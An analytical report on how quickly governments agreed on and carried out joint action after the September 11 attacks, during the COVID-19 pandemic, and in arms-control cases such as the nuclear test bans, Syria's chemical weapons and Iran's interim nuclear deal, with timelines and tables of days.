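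Complying with UN Security Council Resolution 1373 took much longer than adopting it. The resolution gave states 90 days, until December 27, 2001, to report to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee on what they had done.

| When | Reports received |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the 90-day deadline | 122 countries |
| June 27, 2002 | 160 of 189 |
| About a year after the vote | 174, with 16 missing |
| October 31, 2003 | 58 countries late with a second or third report |

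The committee's chairman, Jeremy Greenstock of Britain, called the June figure "remarkable" by UN standards (Aita, *Record Number of Nations Respond to Counter-Terrorism Efforts*, 2002). A year after the vote, seven of the missing countries had not written to the committee at all, according to the United Nations. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 31 October 2003 from the Chairman* (2003) lists the late follow-up reports.

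A country's report to the committee was also weak evidence that it had complied. Some reports ran to dozens of pages, while others were sketchy. Rostow describes the committee's experts pressing governments that reasoned, in effect, that money laundering did not happen in their countries because it was illegal. The committee never set a point at which it would certify a country as compliant, so the time countries took to reach verified compliance cannot be measured. The resolution did change national laws. Before the attacks, only Botswana and Britain had joined all 12 of the UN's terrorism treaties. Within a year, many more governments had ratified them and passed new legislation.

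### Financing rules and the European arrest warrant

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a network of officials that the G7 had founded in 1989, set standards against money laundering. At a special meeting in Washington on October 29 and 30, it added eight recommendations on terrorist financing. The first was to ratify the 1999 treaty and carry out resolution 1373. Others covered informal money transfers, bank wires and charities. Members promised to assess themselves by the end of the year and to comply by June 2002. The recommendations were not legally binding, so no parliament had to approve them, though many countries needed new laws to follow them.

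The European arrest warrant is a better test, because it required governments to give up some control over their own citizens. Extradition between European Union countries had usually required approval from a minister, who could refuse for political reasons. Under the warrant, judges decide, normally within 60 days. For 32 categories of serious crime, judges no longer check whether the act is an offense in both countries.

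The European Commission proposed the European Arrest Warrant on September 19, eight days after the attacks. EU leaders had called for simpler extradition in 1999, and the Commission was already working on it. Fourteen of the 15 governments had agreed by December 7. Italy wanted a much shorter list of crimes, but Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi gave in on December 11. Ministers adopted the law in June 2002, and it applied from January 1, 2004, when only eight countries were ready. Italy passed its law implementing the warrant in April 2005. Three months later, Germany's constitutional court struck down the German version because it didn't protect citizens enough, and the parliament had to write another.

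| Text | Groundwork before the attacks | Days to agreed terms | Action in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 1999 financing treaty; sanctions on the Taliban | 17 | Binding at once; national laws followed over years |
| FATF recommendations | Money-laundering rules from 1990 | 49 | Members' target was June 2002, about nine months |
| European arrest warrant | 1999 request from EU leaders | 91 | 842 days, in about half the member countries |
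| Comprehensive convention on terrorism | Indian draft from 1996 | Still not agreed | None |

Terrorism was only one of the warrant's 32 categories, alongside fraud, car theft and others with no connection to September 11. In a crisis, governments can adopt whatever draft is closest to ready, including parts they would otherwise have debated for longer.

### Why some decisions were fast

Almost no governments defended al-Qaeda, and several had their own reasons to support action against it. Russia, for instance, blamed Chechen terrorists for bombings in Moscow and had chaired the Security Council when it imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999.

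The United States also told other governments exactly what it wanted. It made seven demands of Pakistan and eight requests of NATO, so they could answer yes or no without first working out a common plan. This worked because the United States was leading the response and would do most of the fighting, whereas equal partners would have had to write the list together.

Cooperation required little of most participants. A NATO ally could vote to invoke Article 5 and send nothing, and a Security Council member could vote for rules that its own laws already met. When cooperation required more, how quickly a state agreed depended on the consequences of refusing. Pakistan risked a great deal by agreeing, but it agreed within hours because refusing looked worse. Uzbekistan, which faced threats from the Taliban but no comparable threat from the United States, bargained for weeks.

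Ready drafts saved time on every text in the table that governments agreed on, but having a draft did not guarantee agreement. India had proposed a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 1996, and a UN committee was already negotiating it when the attacks came. On October 1, 2001, Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged governments to finish it, and he personally joined the effort that autumn. Delegates came close but could not agree on a definition of terrorism, mainly because some governments wanted to exempt people resisting foreign occupation. Rostow thinks these governments wanted to keep terrorism available as a weapon. The governments said they were protecting legitimate struggles for liberation, above all that of the Palestinians.

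In the weeks after the attacks, governments accepted resolution 1373, but they have still not agreed on the convention, which they debated at the same time and with the same enemy in mind. The resolution needed the votes of a 15-member council and let each country decide who was a terrorist, whereas the convention needed broad consent to a single definition of terrorism, which would also have applied to conflicts unrelated to al-Qaeda.

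## Cooperation between governments in the COVID-19 pandemic

On January 30, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared the new coronavirus a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest level of alarm its rules then allowed. The virus threatened every country, and no government wanted it to spread. Yet the G20 took 76 days after the declaration to agree on its first specific joint measure, and the WHO's members took more than five years to adopt a treaty for the next pandemic, which no country can sign yet.

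First contact took no time, because the declaration reached every government on the same day. The table counts days from the declaration, and its first column gives the day each step was proposed.

| Joint step | Proposed | Agreed terms | Action in effect | Checked compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement | 43 | 46 | 47, through national measures | 495, by academics |
| G20 leaders' statement | 47 | 56 | Mostly measures already under way | 228, by academics |
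| Debt suspension | 55 | 76 | 92 | Amounts still preliminary on day 760 |
| Vaccine and treatment partnership | 56 | 85 | 95 (first large pledges) | No agreed test |
| COVAX, its vaccine-buying arm | 85 | 126 (launch) | 391 (first delivery outside India) | 391, for that delivery |
| Security Council ceasefire resolution | 53 | 153 | Almost none | 187, by an outside research group |

### The genome and the expert missions

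Scientists shared the most useful information about the virus before the WHO declared an emergency. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai finished sequencing the genome on January 5. On January 11 Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, posted the sequence on a public website with Zhang's agreement. Laboratories elsewhere could then design tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design on January 13.

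The virus's genome sequence could have come out even sooner. China's health commission had told laboratories on January 3 not to publish findings about the virus without permission, and officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. But Holmes needed only Zhang's consent to publish the sequence, and nobody could withdraw it once it was online.

The WHO had to negotiate with China before it could send experts there. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on January 28, and the two agreed that international experts would visit. An advance party arrived 13 days later, and the full team of Chinese and foreign experts worked from February 16 to 24.

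A second mission, to study where the virus came from, took far longer to arrange. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, called for the study on May 19, 2020, and the foreign experts landed in Wuhan 240 days later. By then the US government was blaming China for the pandemic, so China had more to lose from the findings. The WHO needed China's permission to enter, which let China bargain over the terms. Some of the experts later said they had asked for raw data on early patients and not received it.

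### The leaders' video meetings

The G7's leaders held their first emergency videoconference on March 16, 2020, and the G20's followed ten days later. In 2008, the G20's leaders first met 60 days after Lehman Brothers failed. In 2020, they met 56 days after the WHO declared an international public health emergency, although their group already existed and they did not have to travel. The delay was only 15 days if counted from March 11, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic.

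In their statement, the G7 leaders asked their health and finance ministers to coordinate every week and promised to pool data on the virus. Kirton (2020), in *Crisis Compliance with G7 Leaders' Videoconference Commitments*, was encouraged by the trillions of dollars in national measures that members announced by the end of the next day, including €500 billion in German loans to firms. But governments had strong reasons to take these measures anyway, so they may not have resulted from the leaders' call. The same doubt applies to the more than $5 trillion that the G20 (2020) leaders said they were injecting into the world economy. *Assessing the G20 Virtual Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that this was a sum of what members were already doing.

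UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the G20's leaders to adopt a joint "wartime" plan to suppress the virus. According to an Associated Press report in Inquirer's *Unlike 2008 crisis, pandemic has no leader, no global plan* (2020), the leaders did not respond. A letter from 165 former leaders, scientists and others on April 6 also got no response. Kirton and Warren (2020), in *Selected Steps against a Comprehensive Threat*, called the G20's statement welcome but slow and selective.

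The *2020 G20 Extraordinary Virtual Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Cicci and Popova, 2020), an academic scorecard, rated how well members had kept 11 of the G20's 47 promises after two months. Members scored 100 percent on protecting jobs and 98 percent on fiscal support, which mainly helped their own citizens. They scored 68 percent on strengthening the WHO, 60 percent on working with international organizations and 50 percent on avoiding unnecessary interference with trade. A score of 50 percent means partial compliance, or as much backsliding as progress.

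*2020 G7 USA Virtual Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2021) gave the G7 a much higher score, averaging about 95 percent over 14 months. That score is hard to trust because it includes full marks for the United States for supporting the WHO, although President Donald Trump announced during that period that the country was leaving the organization (his successor, Joe Biden, reversed the decision). Cicci and Popova gave the United States the lowest possible mark on a similar promise. When promises are vague, a scorecard can count almost any helpful act as compliance.

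The G7's leaders issued no other joint statement in 2020. They postponed their June summit and never held it, so 2020 was the first year since 1975 without a full summit.

### Three weeks to suspend debts

The G20's most concrete joint act was to let the poorest countries temporarily stop repaying government loans. The IMF and the World Bank asked for a suspension on March 25, the G7's finance ministers backed it on April 14, and the G20 agreed the next day, according to the OECD. The suspension began on May 1 (IMF, 2020).

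China was the most important lender because it had lent heavily to poor countries without joining the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western governments that renegotiate debts together. The Bretton Woods Project's *G20 communique analysis spring meetings 2020* (2020) reports that the debt deal came after China committed to align with the Club's efforts. All the creditors then used the same term sheet. On April 14, the day before they agreed, Trump halted American funding for the WHO and accused it of mishandling the outbreak. The United States and China could therefore agree as lenders while quarreling about the virus.

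The terms made agreement easier. Borrowers would repay later, so creditors gave up little, and the first suspension of debt payments ran only to the end of 2020. The finance ministers' communiqué, G20 (2020), also let each creditor take part under its own laws and procedures. In Fearon's model of bargaining, governments should reach short-term deals like this one quickly.

The relief was modest. The World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022) reports that 48 of 73 eligible countries took part and postponed $12.9 billion in payments over 20 months, an average of about $270 million each. The G20 could only ask private lenders to join, and one did. The World Bank and the IMF monitored how borrowers spent the money. The postponed amounts were still preliminary in February 2022 because many borrowers had not yet settled the exact figures with their creditors.

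### A hundred days for a ceasefire resolution

On March 23, 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a ceasefire in every war so that governments and aid workers could deal with the virus. By early April, he had reported positive responses from armed groups in almost a dozen countries. The UN Security Council endorsed the appeal on July 1, 100 days after he made it. Most of what follows comes from *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), a day-by-day account by Security Council Report, a group that tracks the Council.

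Members of the UN Security Council were already divided over the pandemic before the ceasefire appeal. On March 18 Estonia proposed a short press statement, and China and South Africa questioned whether a pandemic was the Council's business. Meanwhile, President Emmanuel Macron of France was trying to get the five permanent members, who each have a veto, to agree on a ceasefire resolution. Those talks stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus to China by name.

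Tunisia then drafted a separate resolution with the other elected members. South Africa wanted it to encourage lifting sanctions that hampered the response, and the Europeans thought the United States would never accept that. Tunisia put the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless someone objects by a deadline, and South Africa objected. By mid-April France had settled two of the disputes among the permanent members. The resolution would call the disease COVID-19, and the ceasefire would exempt operations against terrorist groups.

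Trump's suspension of WHO funding on April 14 opened a new dispute over whether the resolution should mention the organization. The United States now refused any mention, while China insisted on one and could point out that the Security Council had mentioned the WHO in earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola. France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the result on April 23. The United States offered to drop all its other changes, including a demand for "transparency" aimed at China, if the resolution did not mention the WHO.

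In early May the two drafters, France and Tunisia, thought they had found a compromise, a reference to the UN's "specialized health agencies" that did not name the WHO. American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to accept it. The drafters put the text under the silence procedure on May 7, and the United States objected. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) attributes the reversal to Washington. Estonia and Germany suggested a shorter text about the ceasefire alone, without success. Some members wanted to call a vote to see whether the United States or China would veto a ceasefire in a pandemic, but France and Tunisia declined.

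The eventual solution was to refer to the WHO indirectly, by saying that the Council had "considered" a General Assembly resolution of April 2 that acknowledged the organization's crucial role. The United States approved this wording and China accepted it. The drafters put the final text forward on June 28, 52 days after the May compromise failed. Russia complained about a late change to wording related to sanctions but proposed no amendment, and the vote was unanimous, as UN News (2020) reported.

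Crisis Group found that nobody fundamentally opposed the ceasefire once the text exempted counterterrorism. But it was nobody's overwhelming priority either, and one diplomat called the process "trivial". This low priority probably explains the delay better than the depth of the disagreement. Each week without a resolution did little harm to Washington or Beijing, while giving way would have meant conceding a point about who was responsible for the pandemic.

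By August 4 only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had explicitly cited the resolution in offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Many groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal in the spring were fighting again. A resolution in April might have encouraged some of them to hold back, though Crisis Group, which had argued for one at the time, concedes there are strong reasons to doubt that it would have.

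### Export restrictions

Governments acted fastest when keeping supplies from each other. Evenett (2020), in *Tackling Coronavirus*, counted 24 governments that had banned or limited exports of medical equipment, medicines or their ingredients between the start of 2020 and March 11. Sixteen bans dated from March. By March 21 the count had reached 54.

Five days later the G20's leaders promised to keep medical supplies moving across borders, "consistent with the needs of our citizens". The CSIS economists read that phrase as a diplomatic way of saying that governments would do whatever served the national interest. The leaders also accepted emergency measures that were "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary", which let governments present their existing restrictions as acceptable.

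*Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a note by the staff of the World Trade Organization (WTO), found restrictions in 80 countries and customs territories by April 23. The figure is not directly comparable with Evenett's, since it includes limits on food and toilet paper. The note also shows how little governments told each other. Of the 46 WTO members with restrictions (counting the European Union as one), only 13 had formally notified the organization. The staff had to find many of the others' restrictions through official websites and news reports.

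World trade rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve critical shortages of essential goods, so they did not protect importers when importers needed them. Members also had up to six months to report a new measure. A ban can temporarily lower prices and increase supplies at home, so each government had some reason to impose one. The WTO's staff warned that a ban could also lead other countries to retaliate or stop relying on imports, leaving everyone with less.

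### COVAX and the wait for vaccines

The G20's leaders called in March for a global initiative to speed up vaccines, tests and treatments. The WHO, France, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation launched one on April 24, without the United States. A pledging conference ten days later raised €7.4 billion. COVAX, the part that would buy vaccines, followed on June 4. Richer countries could buy their own doses through it, and donors would pay for poorer countries' doses. Pooling orders would spread the risk that a particular vaccine failed.

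By the time COVAX opened, Britain and the United States had already reserved hundreds of millions of doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine. COVAX had to raise money and sign up members while governments that already had money were ordering their own doses. China joined in October 2020 and the United States in January 2021.

On February 24, 2021, Ghana became the first country outside India to receive COVAX doses, according to Gavi's *COVID-19 vaccine doses shipped by the COVAX Facility head to Ghana* (2021). The delivery came eight months after COVAX's launch, according to Cyprus Mail's *First vaccine doses dispatched by COVAX arrive in Ghana* (2021), and 78 days after Britain started vaccinating its public. The flight carried 600,000 doses, enough to give two each to about 1 percent of Ghanaians. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2021) said the program had so far fallen short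 of hopes that it would quickly deliver doses to the most vulnerable.

The eleven-week gap was very short compared with that for earlier vaccines, which had reached poor countries years after rich ones. COVAX's larger problem was volume. It aimed to deliver at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to the WHO, but shipped its billionth only in January 2022. Ghana's doses came from the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main early supplier. India held back vaccine exports from March 2021, when infections there surged, and the institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November.

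### Preparing for the next pandemic

One way the WHO's members tried to fix the rules was to amend the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which the WHO had declared the emergency. They adopted the amendments on June 1, 2024, after about 18 months of talks, and these took effect on September 19, 2025, 2,059 days after the declaration. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They did not have to wait for approval from dozens of parliaments, because amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object in time. The United States objected in July 2025.

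The other was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Members decided to negotiate it on December 1, 2021, and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The WHO dates its adoption to May 20, 2025 (day 1,937). Members reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest subject, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to a later annex.

Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that used them would provide vaccines, tests and drugs in return. Under the adopted text, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Countries without a vaccine industry want firm guarantees before they share samples, while countries with one worry that strict conditions would slow research or drive companies away.

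The pandemic agreement opens for signature only after members adopt its annex, according to the page on the talks from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The original plan was to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in 2026 (WHO, 2025). In May 2026 negotiators asked for more time, and the new deadline is May 2027, or an earlier special session (WHO, 2026). Every member supported the extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. In June the WHO appealed directly to national leaders in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026).

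In September, negotiators were still discussing basic questions, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part. A calm week of talks ended without consensus, and afterward a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Three days after the session ended, one of the agreement's architects took the opposite view (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). On November 13, members recommitted to the May 2027 date (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they meet it, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the emergency declaration and will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

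*It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), by the Independent Panel that reviewed the handling of COVID-19, argues that full implementation would replace the chaos of 2020 with an orderly response. But the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

### Why a shared threat was not enough

Christoph Heusgen, Germany's ambassador to the UN, blamed a lack of leadership. He told the Security Council that the G20 had "both the leadership and the power" to respond in 2008, but that nobody brought the two together in 2020. Demekas, of the London School of Economics, thinks the comparison with 2008 is misleading and that the G20 would do better with less ambitious rhetoric and more pragmatic goals. The Lowy Institute notes that finance ministries and central banks still hold the real decision-making power in the G20. This helps to explain why the debt suspension was the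 group's most concrete action, since health was largely outside those officials' field.

The Security Council's response to Ebola in 2014 is a closer comparison. The Council adopted a resolution 41 days after the WHO declared Ebola an emergency, compared with 153 days for COVID-19. The United States and China worked together on the outbreak, and neither blamed the other for it. Because the disease was concentrated in three West African countries, the large powers were not competing for the same masks and medicines. UN peacekeepers who could help were already in one of those countries.

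Disputes over blame hurt cooperation most where a text or a visit could assign fault, as in the ceasefire resolution and the mission to study the virus's origins. On March 25, 2020, the G7's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because, according to press reports cited by CSIS, the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". Blame was less of an obstacle in negotiations over debt payments because the term sheet did not have to mention where the virus came from.

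Scarcity would have strained cooperation even between allies. France and Germany both restricted exports of protective equipment in early March, at the expense of their European Union partners. The Federal Reserve could enlarge its swap lines that month because it could create dollars, but no government could produce enough masks in a week, so exporting them reduced the supply at home. The shared threat worsened the shortage by raising demand everywhere at once.

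Prior commitments helped only if they still applied in a shortage. The central banks' standing swap lines and the Paris Club's habits of working together still applied, but the trade rules did not because they made an exception for critical goods. The Pandemic Agreement's promised share of vaccines could fail in the same way if a country that makes vaccines puts its own citizens first, as India did in 2021.

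## How fast adversaries have agreed to limit weapons and let each other check

In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed in three days of talks on how to rid Syria of chemical weapons, and inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later. Washington and Moscow had earlier spent nine years negotiating their first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Rivals that limit their weapons give up something that might protect them from each other, so each wants to know that the other has complied.

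The table lists five fast cases. Only the Syrian case began with a sudden trigger. Times for the other four run from the first public offer or the first day of the talks that succeeded.

| Agreement | Clock starts | Days to agreed terms | Days to action in effect | Days to checked compliance | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | August 22, 1958 | Never written down | 73 | No inspections | A firm end date |
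| Limited Test Ban Treaty | July 15, 1963 | 10 | 87 | No inspections | Underground tests |
| Matching nuclear withdrawals | September 27, 1991 | 8 | 1 (first American step) | Never | Agreed numbers |
| Syrian chemical weapons | August 21, 2013 | 24 | 46 | 71, for declared production equipment | Whatever Syria did not declare |
| Interim nuclear deal with Iran | October 15, 2013 | 40 | 97 | 97, for the first steps | Long-term limits |

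### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain stopped too. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so it gave up little by making the offer. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. On August 22, the day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would open. Britain made the same offer.

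The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs after the talks opened, the second on November 3, and then stopped. The moratorium lasted 1,033 days without a signed agreement. At the end of August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready during the moratorium, when the United States had no right to inspect on site.

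The treaty talks had meanwhile stalled over underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. By early 1963 the United States had cut its demand to seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three. The numbers were close, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and the two sides had not settled what inspectors could do on a visit.

On July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and initialed a treaty on July 25, working from a draft the two Western governments had proposed in August 1962. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on October 10.

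The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took nearly five years, counting from the opening of the Geneva talks in 1958. The final round took only ten days because the negotiators had a draft and had dropped the part they could not agree on. Testing continued underground, and France and China did not join.

### Matching withdrawals in 1991

The failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev by Soviet hard-liners in August 1991 left American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons in a country that was breaking up. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. American bombers came off alert the next day.

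Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and on October 5 Gorbachev replied with a closely matching list and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Neither man needed a legislature's approval. The Americans finished their withdrawals by July 2, 1992, 279 days after Bush's speech.

The two governments never agreed on how many weapons their promises covered, and neither gave the other the right to check. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all of its pledges, and outsiders have no agreed starting figure to test the charge against. Both governments could tolerate the lack of checks in 1991 because each had its own reasons to withdraw the weapons. American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery once the Cold War was over, and Gorbachev feared losing control of his.

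According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former advocates of binding treaties decided during the 1990s that voluntary transparency and joint projects to secure weapons could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster than treaties could.

### Syria in 2013, step by step

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. United Nations investigators were already in Damascus, where Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had sent them three days earlier to look into previous allegations of chemical attacks. According to CIPS's *Disarming Syria* (2013), which describes the mission, this was the first such team to include staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW is the permanent inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons.

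President Barack Obama blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb Syria, then decided to ask Congress first. On September 9 a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over every chemical weapon within a week, but that it couldn't be done. Within hours Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov seriously proposed the idea, and Syria welcomed it.

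| Step | Date | Days from the attack | Days from the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavrov's proposal | September 9, 2013 | 19 | |
| US–Russian framework | September 14 | 24 | 0 |
| Syria's first list of weapons and sites | September 19 | 29 | 5 |
| OPCW decision and Security Council resolution | September 27 | 37 | 13 |
| First inspectors arrive | October 1 | 41 | 17 |
| First destruction | October 6 | 46 | 22 |
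| All declared production equipment destroyed | October 31 | 71 | 47 |
| First chemicals leave Syria | January 7, 2014 | 139 | 115 |
| Last declared chemicals leave | June 23, 2014 | 306 | 282 |
| OPCW announces that the last of them are destroyed | January 4, 2016 | 866 | 842 |

Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva from September 12 to 14 with teams of weapons experts. Their framework gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and set a target of mid-2014 for eliminating them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14 and agreed to apply it at once, before it formally took effect there on October 14.

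The framework did not bind Syria, so the OPCW's executive council and the UN Security Council had to act. A dispute over whether the Security Council should threaten force took up much of the next 13 days. On September 27, the OPCW's council approved the timetable. Later that day, the Security Council passed a resolution saying it would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

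A team of 19 arrived in Damascus on October 1, 2013, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013). Five days later, Syrian workers began cutting up missile warheads, bombs and mixing equipment with cutting torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Syria chemical weapons destruction begins* (2013). By October 22, during a civil war, the inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 facilities that Syria had declared. Some of the other four were too dangerous to reach. By the end of the month, Syria had destroyed all its declared production equipment, and its chemicals were under tamper-proof seals, according to Dunya News' *Key dates since Syria's 2013 chemical attack*.

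The inspectors could start so soon because the OPCW already employed them, and nine had just served in the UN investigation, as InDepthNews' *Syria starts abandoning chemical weapons* notes. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands flew the teams in, and Canada transported armored vehicles that the United States had supplied.

Removing about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals took much longer. Convoys had to cross a war zone to the port of Latakia, and Syria missed the interim deadlines. No country had agreed to destroy the most dangerous chemicals on its own territory (Albania refused in November), so the United States equipped a ship to neutralize them at sea.

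The speed of the Syria deal makes it look like stronger evidence of how fast rivals can agree to limit their weapons than it is. The United States and Russia were bargaining over a third country's arsenal, and neither gave up any weapons of its own. Assad agreed under threat of attack and on the advice of Russia, the ally he depended on.

### What Syria did not declare

In October 2013 the OPCW reported that its inspections corroborated Syria's declaration about the facilities visited, but the inspections could not show that the declaration was complete. From 2014 the inspectors raised 26 issues with it, many involving weapons or chemicals they could not account for. Government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria took none of the required steps.

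The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been part of the program. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these locations. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly.

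In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. By then Syria had also reported another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open in late November (Euronews, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تتحقق من تدمير 42 قنبلة في سوريا*, 2026). Even the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said in an interview that he doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible (quoted in Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

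The time needed to verify Syria's compliance depends on whether that includes looking for undeclared facilities. Inspectors took three weeks from their arrival to check most of the declared facilities, but the search for undeclared ones has taken more than twelve years, and the government has cooperated for only the last two.

The 2013 deal on Syria's chemical weapons was still worth having. It took 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of a country at war, and the air strikes threatened that year would probably have destroyed far less. But governments could not rely on the deal to rule out another sarin attack.

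### Iran's interim deal

American and Iranian officials prepared for the Iranian nuclear talks in secret meetings in Oman that began in 2012. On October 15, 2013, Iran met in Geneva with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. On November 24 they agreed that Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dispose of its stock enriched to nearly 20 percent and freeze most other nuclear work, in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. The stock mattered because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 20 percent.

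The deal took effect on January 20, 2014, after further talks on how to carry it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, confirmed Iran's first steps the same day. The agency already inspected Iran's enrichment plants regularly, so the new terms mainly allowed it to visit them daily.

The interim terms lasted six months and could be renewed. They postponed decisions on how much uranium Iran could enrich in the long run and most questions about its past weapons research. The same governments took another 597 days to agree on a lasting deal, in July 2015. That deal covered more, which may explain some of the extra time, but the delay fits Fearon's argument that longer-lasting deals take longer to settle.

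### Three slow treaties

| Treaty | Negotiations | Years to signature | Years from signature to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | From the first American draft, August 1965, to July 1968 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| First strategic arms reduction treaty (START I) | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | From the first working group, March 1980, to January 1993 | 12.8 | 4.3 |

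The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted such a ban, but they argued for years about whether NATO allies could share control of American weapons and who would inspect European reactors. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank.

START I limited missiles, bombers and warheads, and allowed twelve kinds of on-site inspection. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983 and returned in 1985. It dissolved five months after signing the treaty, which could not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

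The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow both to negotiate and to take effect. It needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and the US Senate approved it more than four years after the United States signed, five days before it took effect. That delay is about average for the United States, which typically takes two years to send a signed multilateral treaty to the Senate and two more to ratify it.

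Good medians for the length of arms negotiations are hard to find, but there are better figures for the time between agreement and entry into force. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 21 treaties on subjects other than intellectual property, which took a median of 1.86 years to take effect and a mean of 3.42. The sample is small and mixed, but compared with it, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took a typical amount of time and the other two were slow. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, finds that states take longer to join disarmament treaties that impose stronger obligations.

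### What the fast cases had in common

In three of the five fast cases (the 1958 moratorium, the 1991 withdrawals and the Iranian deal), leaders acted on existing authority. For Syria, the Security Council and the OPCW provided the authority in 13 days. Only the Limited Test Ban Treaty went to the Senate, which approved it less than two months after it was signed. Without ratification, the same leader or the next could reverse a commitment as easily as it was made, as Khrushchev did with the moratorium in 1961.

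Existing drafts and inspectorates saved even more time. States took 17 years to write the Chemical Weapons Convention and bring it into force, but Syria could join it in a few days, and the OPCW could send people who had spent their careers inspecting chemical plants. If Kerry and Lavrov had needed to write the rules and train the inspectors first, they could hardly have had anyone in Damascus by October.

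All five agreements also left something difficult for later. This is a reasonable way to gain time, as long as what is left out cannot cause the disaster in the meantime.

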